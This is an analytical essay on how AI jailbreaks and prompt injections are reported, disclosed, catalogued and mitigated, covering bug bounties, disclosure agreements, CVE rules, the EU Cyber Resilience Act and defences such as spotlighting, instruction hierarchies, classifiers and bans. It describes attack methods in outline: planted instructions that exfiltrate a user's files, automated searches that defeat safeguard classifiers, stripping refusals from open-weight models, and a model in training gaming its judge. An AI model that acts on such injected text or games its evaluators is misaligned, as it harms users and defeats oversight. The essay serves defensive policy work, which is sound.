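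Anthropic then tested the report by giving the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of Fable 5's unusual abilities. This kind of test has no real counterpart in ordinary software. Nobody assessing the missing login check would have asked whether other landlords' websites leaked the same statements. The comparison makes sense for a jailbreak because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from the jailbreak.

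The people involved disagreed about whether there was a flaw. Willison (2026) quotes an article from The Atlantic in which Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, describes reading the report at Anthropic's request. She said she was not being paid, and called what she saw "the model working as intended". Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the technique had got through part of that margin without reaching anything dangerous. On that account the safeguard failed, but the failure gave an attacker almost nothing. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, with two products offline, but it named the models it used for comparison, so others could try to repeat the test.

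Anthropic still fixed the bypass. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it said that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A login check that let a stranger in once every hundred attempts would not count as a repair. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, whereas the login check on the statement page did not keep any tenant from her own statement.

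### The bounties and the open channel

Anthropic launched its first bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024, asking experienced researchers to apply for an invitation. The best published results come from a public contest it ran in February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the model was supposed to refuse. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model in one week. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. These figures are useful because they include failed attempts as well as successes, showing that the safeguards stopped nearly every participant but were still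 bypassed within days.

A later Anthropic programme, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, had researchers attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. The current one, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), runs all year. Accepted participants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the live classifiers. They earn money if they find a new, universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to those questions, and Anthropic sets the amount using an unpublished internal rubric.

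OpenAI's bounties have a similar design. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get a model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. That August, OpenAI (2025) explained that in the next round, for GPT-5, the prompt must also not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions, all on biology, and heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reported that it covered the model only in the Codex desktop application. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward.

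Fixed questions solve several of the tenant's problems. The grader knows in advance what a correct answer contains, the model is known, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. But a researcher who finds a reliable way to get one very dangerous answer has not met the main test, and OpenAI decides whether to give any smaller award. The current terms of both programmes also name only biology, so a chemical jailbreak has no obvious place in either.

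Anthropic opened its third channel when Fable 5 returned. Researchers use it to report possible cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne. Anthropic has published a long list of what the classifiers should block, from writing ransomware to developing exploits, and what they should allow. A trick that gets Claude to reveal its standing instructions, for example, is out of scope because Anthropic already publishes them. The terms in the table come from the companies' pages and, for the cyber channel, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

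| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top payment | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication by the finder | Only with Anthropic's express consent | The GPT-5.5 agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
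| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

### Non-disclosure agreements

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that the non-disclosure agreements protect the developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers before release. They have reported jailbreaks themselves, and people in their line of work would benefit from less restrictive agreements.

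Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mostly to how long the agreements last and how much they cover. A participant in Anthropic's biological bounty can't discuss a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. The agreement doesn't clearly allow her to warn a government or tell OpenAI that the same method works on its model. Anthropic, however, may indefinitely store, share and publish whatever she submits. Under older disclosure norms, they write, a finder accepted an embargo of a few months and could privately tell other affected parties in the meantime. They quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

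Anthropic's rules for ordinary software are much closer to those norms. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict reports to other organisations. For flaws that Claude finds in other people's code, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 90 days before disclosure. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic likewise asks finders only to coordinate the timing. The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because the bug bounty and responsible disclosure policies both make finders wait for written notice from Anthropic before they publish, and neither sets a deadline for that notice.

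The restriction on warning other developers may be the most harmful, because a universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, however, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A member could use it to pass on a report that the finder isn't allowed to share. Outsiders can't tell how often members do this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish that information.

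There is a good case for keeping some details secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak as more serious if the technique is publicly known and less serious if a trusted reporter has kept it private. A published jailbreak also stays dangerous for longer than most published software flaws, which are of little use against customers who have installed the patch. A new classifier may block the reported wording but miss a variation on it, and the original may still work on an open-weight model that nobody can update. If a chatbot has already produced instructions for growing a pathogen, they remain usable after the chatbot is fixed. Publishing the test questions would also be harmful, because they indicate which steps experts consider important and the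 developer could not reuse them with confidence.

This last difference may also explain why Anthropic treats biology and cyber differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to pressure because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the government intervened over Fable 5, and the timing does support them. But security researchers also have decades of experience publishing software flaws safely, and defenders usually benefit from what they publish. It is much less clear who could use a published biological jailbreak for defence.

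A developer can keep the prompt and the answers confidential while letting the researcher state that she found a universal jailbreak in a named model in March and that it still worked in June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this kind of agreement, which would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, allow a general account after a fix or a set period, and make exceptions for governments and other affected developers. This seems a clear improvement on the current terms, although someone would have to decide how general the account must be. If many jailbreaks combine simple, public techniques, even a short description might let a skilled reader reproduce one, though there would also be less to keep secret.

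Strict terms may also drive finders away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite largely critical comments on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, including one from an interested user who thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". They add that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. The comments are too few to show how many capable people have stayed away, but they do show that the reward is not the only incentive that matters, which was one of the questions Kate S and Kirk had left open.

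### Safe harbour for researchers

Anyone who tests a safeguard has to try to get harmful output, which usually breaks the developer's usage policy. In conventional security research, companies handle the same problem with safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic's bug bounty policy includes such a promise, but it puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to report them to a separate email address. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude and reports it there therefore can't be sure that the promise covers her.

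Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further, arguing that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. This is a little too strong for Anthropic, which has an email address for reports but doesn't offer clear legal protection to people who use it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts redacted, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of being sued may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports, since a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. One unanswered email isn't enough to establish that, and a shortage of staff would explain the lack of a reply just as well.

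Anthropic could close the gap by adding a sentence that extends its existing promise to jailbreaks. But a company's promise can't make illegal material legal to possess or stop a prosecutor from bringing a case. Anthropic's policy also lets the company alone decide whether someone acted in good faith, and that decision may be hard to predict. Anonymous reporting would offer some protection, but Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 systems allowed it.

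### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent organisation to take over much of this work. In the meantime they want developers to narrow their agreements, publish their grading rubrics, accept reports on many kinds of harm all year round, and share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on both Claude and GPT. At present she might sign an agreement with one company and be unsure whether she may tell the other. Under the proposal, she would register with the clearinghouse, which would verify her identity and take a single report. Its specialists would grade the jailbreak against a rubric all the large developers had helped to write. The clearinghouse would notify both companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt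 at a fix. When the embargo ended, it would help her publish under her own name and pay her from a fund the developers had contributed to. It would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how serious they are and how long the fixes take.

The precedent for this approach is CERT/CC, which has brokered fixes between software suppliers since 1988. That system works partly because a supplier can't suppress a finding forever. A clearinghouse for safeguard bypasses would have less leverage over a slow AI developer because it could not responsibly publish a working biological jailbreak, though it could disclose that the developer had not fixed one. Whether that would put enough pressure on the developer probably depends on how much customers and governments care.

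The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, many of them unfixed. Longpre and colleagues warn that centralising information about flaws creates a target for attackers. The organisation would be independent, but developers would pay for the bounties and help write the rubric. CERT/CC's long record suggests that such problems can be managed for software. The clearinghouse would need better security for biological jailbreaks, because it could not simply wait for the information to become harmless.

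A US executive order of 2 June 2026 established an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In its account of the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to take part. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, regardless of what the people who found them are free to say.

### How FLARE-AI sends a report to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is a smaller step in the same direction. Two of them work in the CERT division of CERT/CC's parent institute, and the team consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the design. Barton-Cooper and Gleave date the system's release to July 2026.

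The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and ends. Otherwise, the first two answers determine what comes next. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only 6 are compulsory. This is a compromise between reporters, who want short forms, and the people who triage reports, who want detail. In the survey, the shortest form had 7 fields in total and the longest, MITRE's, had 53.

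The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can just download it or choose who should receive it. If she has tagged a particular model, the system suggests developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases that seem relevant, and sends the report to their official email addresses or directly into their systems. If a flaw affects several companies, the report can also go to CERT/CC, which can coordinate a response as it would for a flaw shared by several software products. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

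The tenant with the poison report would find it easier to use FLARE-AI than to choose between the billing company and the developer. She would not have to decide whether she had found a vulnerability, because FLARE-AI accepts any "flaw", which Longpre and colleagues define broadly enough to include a breach of a safety policy. CERT/CC and the developers would still have to decide what to do with her report. FLARE-AI can't make developers read the reports it delivers, and Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. So far they have watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws and have corrected what the researchers found confusing.

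Sending one report to many recipients also makes dangerous evidence harder to control. The opening questions stop a reporter from submitting abuse images but not weapons information, so the tenant has to decide for herself how much of the assistant's answer to leave out before sending the report.

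## The view that jailbreaks do not belong in vulnerability programmes

Many companies would close the tenant's poison report without investigating it, because their vulnerability programmes exclude jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. More than a third of the companies had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Those policies listed jailbreaks 11 times, 8 of them as out of scope, and unauthorised access to data 9 times, always as in scope. The count ended in August 2025, and some companies, including Google, have since changed their rules.

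### The reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

The fullest technical argument is in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads to compute outputs, and argues that a hostile prompt doesn't break that computation. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies in the application that passed the query on. NVIDIA concludes that CVE identifiers should go to applications and frameworks, which have code that someone can repair.

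Before giving a model its own identifier, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the flaw is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because all models are open to the same families of attack and an entry for each would only repeat that fact. It allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned in training, because people can track the specific backdoored file.

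The argument works for the contractor's invoice, since an engineer can repair the refund tool. It is weaker for the poison instructions. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, so answering was a failure by the developer's own standard, even though the model's arithmetic ran correctly. The missing login check would hardly be a flaw either by NVIDIA's reasoning, because the server ran the code as the programmers had written it. The operator could add a filter for questions about poison, but the filter would probably be another model that users could jailbreak.

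A second reason is that jailbreaks are harder to fix. The engineer who repaired the statement page could close the report the same day. For a jailbreak, the developer has to retrain the model or build a classifier, then check how many harmless requests the change blocks. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which a programme built around single reports does not provide. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* also excludes jailbreaks, although the company pays for some in its separate biology programme. The *Safety Bug Bounty* considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 report gives them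 some support, since the company had a new classifier in place within about three weeks.

Many reports also show nothing worse than unwanted text. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats what a search engine would find. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harm that other tools already make possible, such as finding a flaw in open-source software that public scanners could find. That rule might well have excluded Amazon's report on Fable 5.

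Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave in their written policies for excluding AI flaws. Lack of demonstrable impact came up eight times, expected behaviour seven, poor reproducibility five and low risk four. Only two policies cited the impossibility of a patch, although the difficulty of repair gets a lot of attention in the wider debate.

The last reason is volume. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) reports nearly 10,000 submissions that year across all of the company's products, of which nearly 600 earned an award. Meta's staff read about 16 reports for each one they paid for. Jailbreaks would add many more reports, and Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists variable outputs among the things that make them hard to assess. An engineer trying to get a chatbot to repeat an insult has less time for a report of a flaw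 that exposes every tenant's statement. This is a good reason to keep jailbreaks out of the security team's queue, but it does not justify refusing them altogether, because another team could read them.

### The line between misuse and harm to another user

The companies mostly decide which reports they want by asking who is harmed. In *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, written for Microsoft, Ho contrasts a customer who misuses a service chatbot in his own session, coaxing it into producing offensive content, with an attacker whose hidden prompt makes someone else's email assistant reveal confidential data.

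Google's first bounty criteria for generative AI excluded jailbreaks that produce bad content "in your own session" but accepted hidden prompts that change a victim's account (Google, 2023). Google replaced these criteria with a dedicated AI programme in October 2025 but kept roughly the same distinction. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the qualifying bugs include a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. SecurityWeek's report that the new programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues is therefore too broad, since the programme appears to exclude prompt injections that only affect content but accept those that let an attacker do something to a victim.

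Meta asks for "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, and sends other feedback elsewhere. Its scope page doesn't mention jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave count Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude them. SpaceXAI excludes all "model issues" from its bounty programme and gives a separate email address for them.

Microsoft has the most detailed criteria and does not exclude jailbreaks outright. It rates security flaws in AI systems by their effect and assesses harmful content under a separate list of categories. Reports of harmful content can be in scope for investigation, but Microsoft does not give them a severity rating.

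The line is easiest to apply when an assistant leaks a user's files. Suppose an attacker shares a document containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant sends him the victim's private files. Under Microsoft's criteria, this is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" if she has to click something first. Google also accepts such reports. A similar flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion. That flaw went through the whole conventional cycle. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bounty programme, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it as CVE-2024-3303, along with the affected versions.

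A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions is much harder to classify. The tenant who asks about poison uses his own account and sees nobody else's data, so under Google's distinction the report is about content. Microsoft would investigate an answer about chemical weapons if it contained information not readily available to the public. But Google's distinction leaves out victims who don't use the product, and the person the tenant means to poison may never have opened the rent portal. A user who jailbreaks an agent and sends it to attack a stranger's website would also be acting in his own session, though few people would call the result a content issue. Conventional programmes seldom face this problem, because most software flaws harm the people who use the software or whose data it holds.

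The third case is a leaked system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Microsoft states that extracting it is not a vulnerability. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted a leaked prompt only if it contained sensitive information. But according to CIRCL, a prompt injection in OpsTree REMS received the identifier CVE-2026-126767 on 11 November 2026 because a logged-in user could get its chat assistant to disclose its hidden prompt. Google's approach seems the most sensible. A tenant who reads the billing company's prompt gains almost nothing if it only limits the assistant to questions about rent. But the leak is serious if the prompt contains a database password, which the company should remove instead of relying on the model not to reveal it.

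### How an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

The OpsTree record shows that a company's own scope rules don't determine what enters the CVE catalogue. The catalogue has its own rules, and the current version took effect on 25 August 2026. A supplier that is a numbering authority still gets the first chance to decide. OpenAI, for example, has its own CVE assignment process.

Under the CVE Program's rules, the assigner first looks for a security impact, such as more access for an attacker, less availability for users or another violation of security policy. The GitLab flaw clearly has such an impact. The poison answer gives the tenant no access he should not have, so the case for an identifier depends on whether the developer's ban on such answers is a security policy. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition omits the clause about security policies, which is the part that best supports giving identifiers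 to jailbreaks.

The rule on getting past imperfect detection would exclude most new wordings that fool a classifier. It now gives two examples of exceptions: a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective, and a specific vulnerability in how a technique is implemented. A bug that made the classifier skip every message over a certain length would fit the second, and an engineer could fix it like any other software bug.

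Some of the other rules give less support to excluding jailbreaks. Assigners should give a vulnerability an identifier whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a patch is not a reason to refuse one. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree, so a developer could start cataloguing its jailbreaks now. An authority must also let people request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assignment and publication, or it loses its right to decide first. A developer that is a numbering authority would therefore lose that right if the only way to get an identifier from it were a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement.

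People who work on the catalogue have also found these questions difficult. The CVE Program (2025) reported in January that its AI working group had surveyed members on which cases should get identifiers, with "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the playbook covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. This is close to NVIDIA's position. The August 2026 rules on what counts as a vulnerability still contain no separate test for AI, though they commit the programme to consider changes if people agree on a "vulnerability-like" issue.

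### Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act could reach a jailbreak

Following the CVE rules is voluntary, but companies that sell software in the EU must comply with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are broadly software and hardware that connect to a device or network. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in such a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". Its definition of a cyber threat comes from an earlier EU law and includes any action that could harm a system's users or "other persons". On a literal reading, a jailbreak could qualify, because the tenant exploits a weakness in the safeguard and the person he poisons is one of the "other persons".

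The duty to report is narrower. It applies to actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. These reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

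The poisoner arguably lacked the owner's permission because he used the company's system against its terms, but someone who jailbreaks an open-weight model on his own computer has permission because he is the owner. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, because it describes active exploitation as a security breach and gives weaknesses in login functions as an example. It also states that flaws found in good-faith testing should not trigger the duty, so a researcher's jailbreak report would not trigger it.

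Regulators also have a practical reason to read the definition narrowly. From December 2027, manufacturers may only sell products that, on the basis of a risk assessment, have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. If every known type of jailbreak counted, hardly anyone could sell a product with a chatbot. The contractor's invoice fits the definition much better, because he would be using the refund assistant to take the company's money.

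Coverage also depends on how the company delivers the chatbot. The Act extends to remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. If a phone app relies on its maker's own model, the Act would probably cover that model. The Act might not cover the same model on an ordinary website, in which case the same jailbreak could be a regulatory matter only in the app.

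### Where the excluded reports go

The main objection to the companies' position is that people who find serious jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Google points to its in-product reporting tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that the company "cares deeply" about content issues and wants people to use those tools.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two reporting channels. One is a thumbs-down button, after which the user can label the answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or choose "Took a harmful action". They received no acknowledgement and could not track what happened next. The other is a legal form with a field for why the content is unlawful in the user's country and a notice that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe the method, so a researcher with a universal jailbreak could report one bad answer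 but not the technique that produces thousands of them.

The test was small, was run by two people who want the system changed, and can't show what Google does with the reports it receives. A thumbs-down button may work well for spotting a type of bad answer that many users encounter, but it is a poor way to report a dangerous technique that only one person knows. Reporters can at least email SpaceXAI a full description, though Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

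Some channels for reporting AI flaws exist outside companies' formal vulnerability programmes. Piao and colleagues found eight companies that mention AI flaws but send them through a separate channel. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla launched in 2024, takes reports about other companies' products, including four Google models and three from Meta. But it can't make those companies act on the reports.

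Critics also argue that a flaw without an identifier gets little attention. Beck (2025), in *AI security is the new zero-day, and we're not ready*, says that companies often ignore such flaws, but he offers no figures and works for a firm that sells training. Piao and colleagues have better evidence that the policies miss common problems. They compared the policies with 1,130 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that most concerned content safety, which the policies often exclude. The database relies partly on journalists, who are more likely to notice a shocking answer than a quiet data leak, so it probably overstates the share of incidents that concern content safety.

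Microsoft's arrangement addresses much of this criticism, because it accepts most content reports but keeps them separate from security reports. Its weakness is that Microsoft publishes no ranking for the content reports. An answer that reveals little-known facts about a nerve agent and one that insults someone both fall into listed categories, and the criteria don't indicate which one staff should handle first.

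## Whether a weakness in a model can be fixed or only made harder to exploit

Sorting reports helps only if somebody can act on them. A few lines of code fixed the missing login check. A developer that receives a report about the tenant's poison prompt or the contractor's invoice can respond in several ways, but each leaves part of the weakness in place.

### Blocking a phrase and marking untrusted text

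The quickest response is to block the wording that worked. The developer adds the tenant's prompt to a list, and ordinary code rejects any message that contains it. This always stops that exact wording, but if the tenant asks for a bedtime story instead of a play, the prompt no longer matches. Blocking is still worthwhile when a jailbreak is spreading on social media, because most people who try it will paste it unchanged.

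The developer or operator can also give the model a stronger cue about which text to distrust. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, developed at Microsoft. In delimiting, software puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the system prompt includes an instruction never to obey anything between them. In datamarking, software replaces every space in the text with a special character, so the contractor's line might reach the model as "approve^any^refund". In encoding, software encodes the whole text, for example in base64, which capable models can read.

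Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on GPT models from 2023, using 1,000 synthetic documents that each told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate, from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

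An attacker who learns the delimiters can type them into the input, much as a quotation mark in the surname box could end the surname early. Datamarking is harder to forge, because the software can pick a character that normal text never contains and delete any copies from the input. But nothing forces the model to follow the mark, or any other label in a prompt, so a different attack might make the model ignore it. Testing on the 1,000 documents could not show how likely that was, since they all used variations on one simple attack.

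### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks retrieved documents and tool results. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version appeared in 2024, when researchers trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between three levels. For example, the system prompt might limit the refund assistant to duplicate payments while an invoice tells it to approve every refund. Training rewards the model for following the system prompt.

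The model's answers are hard to grade during this training. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a dataset for it, notes that some conflicts between instructions are subtle or subjective, so another language model has to judge the answers. The model in training can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of learning the instruction hierarchy.

Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resisting instructions planted in tool results. In the harder test, which covers search and function calls, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.910. In the easier test, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and Sol scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI later added tests with an automated attacker that keeps looking for new methods.

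Even after this training, a model may give too much weight to a lower-priority request, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the resulting boundary brittle. The training also makes a privileged label more valuable to attackers because, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, the model gives more influence to whatever carries the label, even if the label is wrong. If the billing company's code pasted invoice text into the system prompt, the training would help the contractor by giving that text more influence.

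### Classifiers, bans and withdrawal

A classifier trained on the reported jailbreak and variations of it can block wordings that a list of phrases would not catch. It will still miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, and the developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also block some prompts from legitimate users, who can retry them on a less capable model.

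The strongest public evidence about classifiers comes from an automated attack described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which UK AISI's red team published in February 2026. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with one fully successful attack. The paper reports that the automated attack produced a universal jailbreak against them for about $330, using 660,000 queries. AISI scored the answers to harmful biological questions by how many specific technical details they contained. The average score rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. The attack cost about $210 against the classifier that screened GPT-5's inputs, and the average score was 75.6%.

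The attack is harder than its running costs suggest. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific countermeasures. But AISI describes the attack as a general method rather than a one-off flaw that a patch could remove, and thinks better classifiers alone may not stop it.

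Banning accounts could do more, because the attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries and the classifier flags many of them. AISI used accounts exempt from bans and says an ordinary account would probably have lost access. It therefore recommends monitoring traffic in bulk for suspicious patterns as well as judging individual messages. OpenAI already looks for patterns across conversations, and says in a post about GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, that it treats accounts it considers high-risk more cautiously.

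Bans make it much harder to search for a jailbreak, but only slightly harder to use one that somebody has already found. An attacker could lose fifty accounts during the search, then use the working prompt from a new account or give it to a friend. Bans are also a poor remedy for indirect prompt injection. The contractor's text reaches the model through the billing company's account, so a ban would cut off the victim.

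The developer's last option is to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Fable 5. This stops every attack on that model, along with every legitimate use, but an attacker may turn to another company's model.

### Copies of open-weight models

These responses all depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take that copy back, retrain it, put a classifier in front of it or close an account. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals built into such a model.

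The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, as suppliers of ordinary software do when they can't update their customers' machines. The housing associations would install a patch for the statement page because the flaw exposes their own tenants. Someone who wants poison instructions has no reason to install a version that refuses to give them. With prompt injection, however, the person who runs the model is usually the victim, so a company that uses such a model in its refund assistant would want to switch to a more resistant version if it heard about one.

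AISI sees some early promise in removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous information. But a developer has to do this before release, and it is unclear how precisely it can remove dangerous knowledge while leaving useful knowledge intact.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many defences look good when researchers test them against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

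In each of their attacks, the attacker proposed some text, scored how well it worked, kept the most promising versions and repeated the process. One method used the model's internal calculations to guide the changes, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model repeatedly alter its best attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The table shows how often the automated attacks worked.

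| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
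| | Data Sentinel | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

By contrast, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time.

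Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including a lot of computing power and, when attacking detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. Their description of spotlighting mentions only delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had recommended against, so the result may not apply to the version that uses encoding. Several of the defences were research prototypes, and a company might combine them with account limits that the study did not model.

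The study shows that none of the 12 defences fixed the weakness. It can't show how much harder they made an attack, because Nasr and colleagues chose to test only whether a determined attacker could get through. All the results in the table are therefore consistent with the view that safeguards are a way to make attacks harder.

### The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak

AISI measures the effort an attack takes more directly, by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For one system, they took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that got answers to biological misuse requests. For another, released six months later, they needed more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method. A novice would probably take far longer. But the Trends Report also says that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had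 tested.

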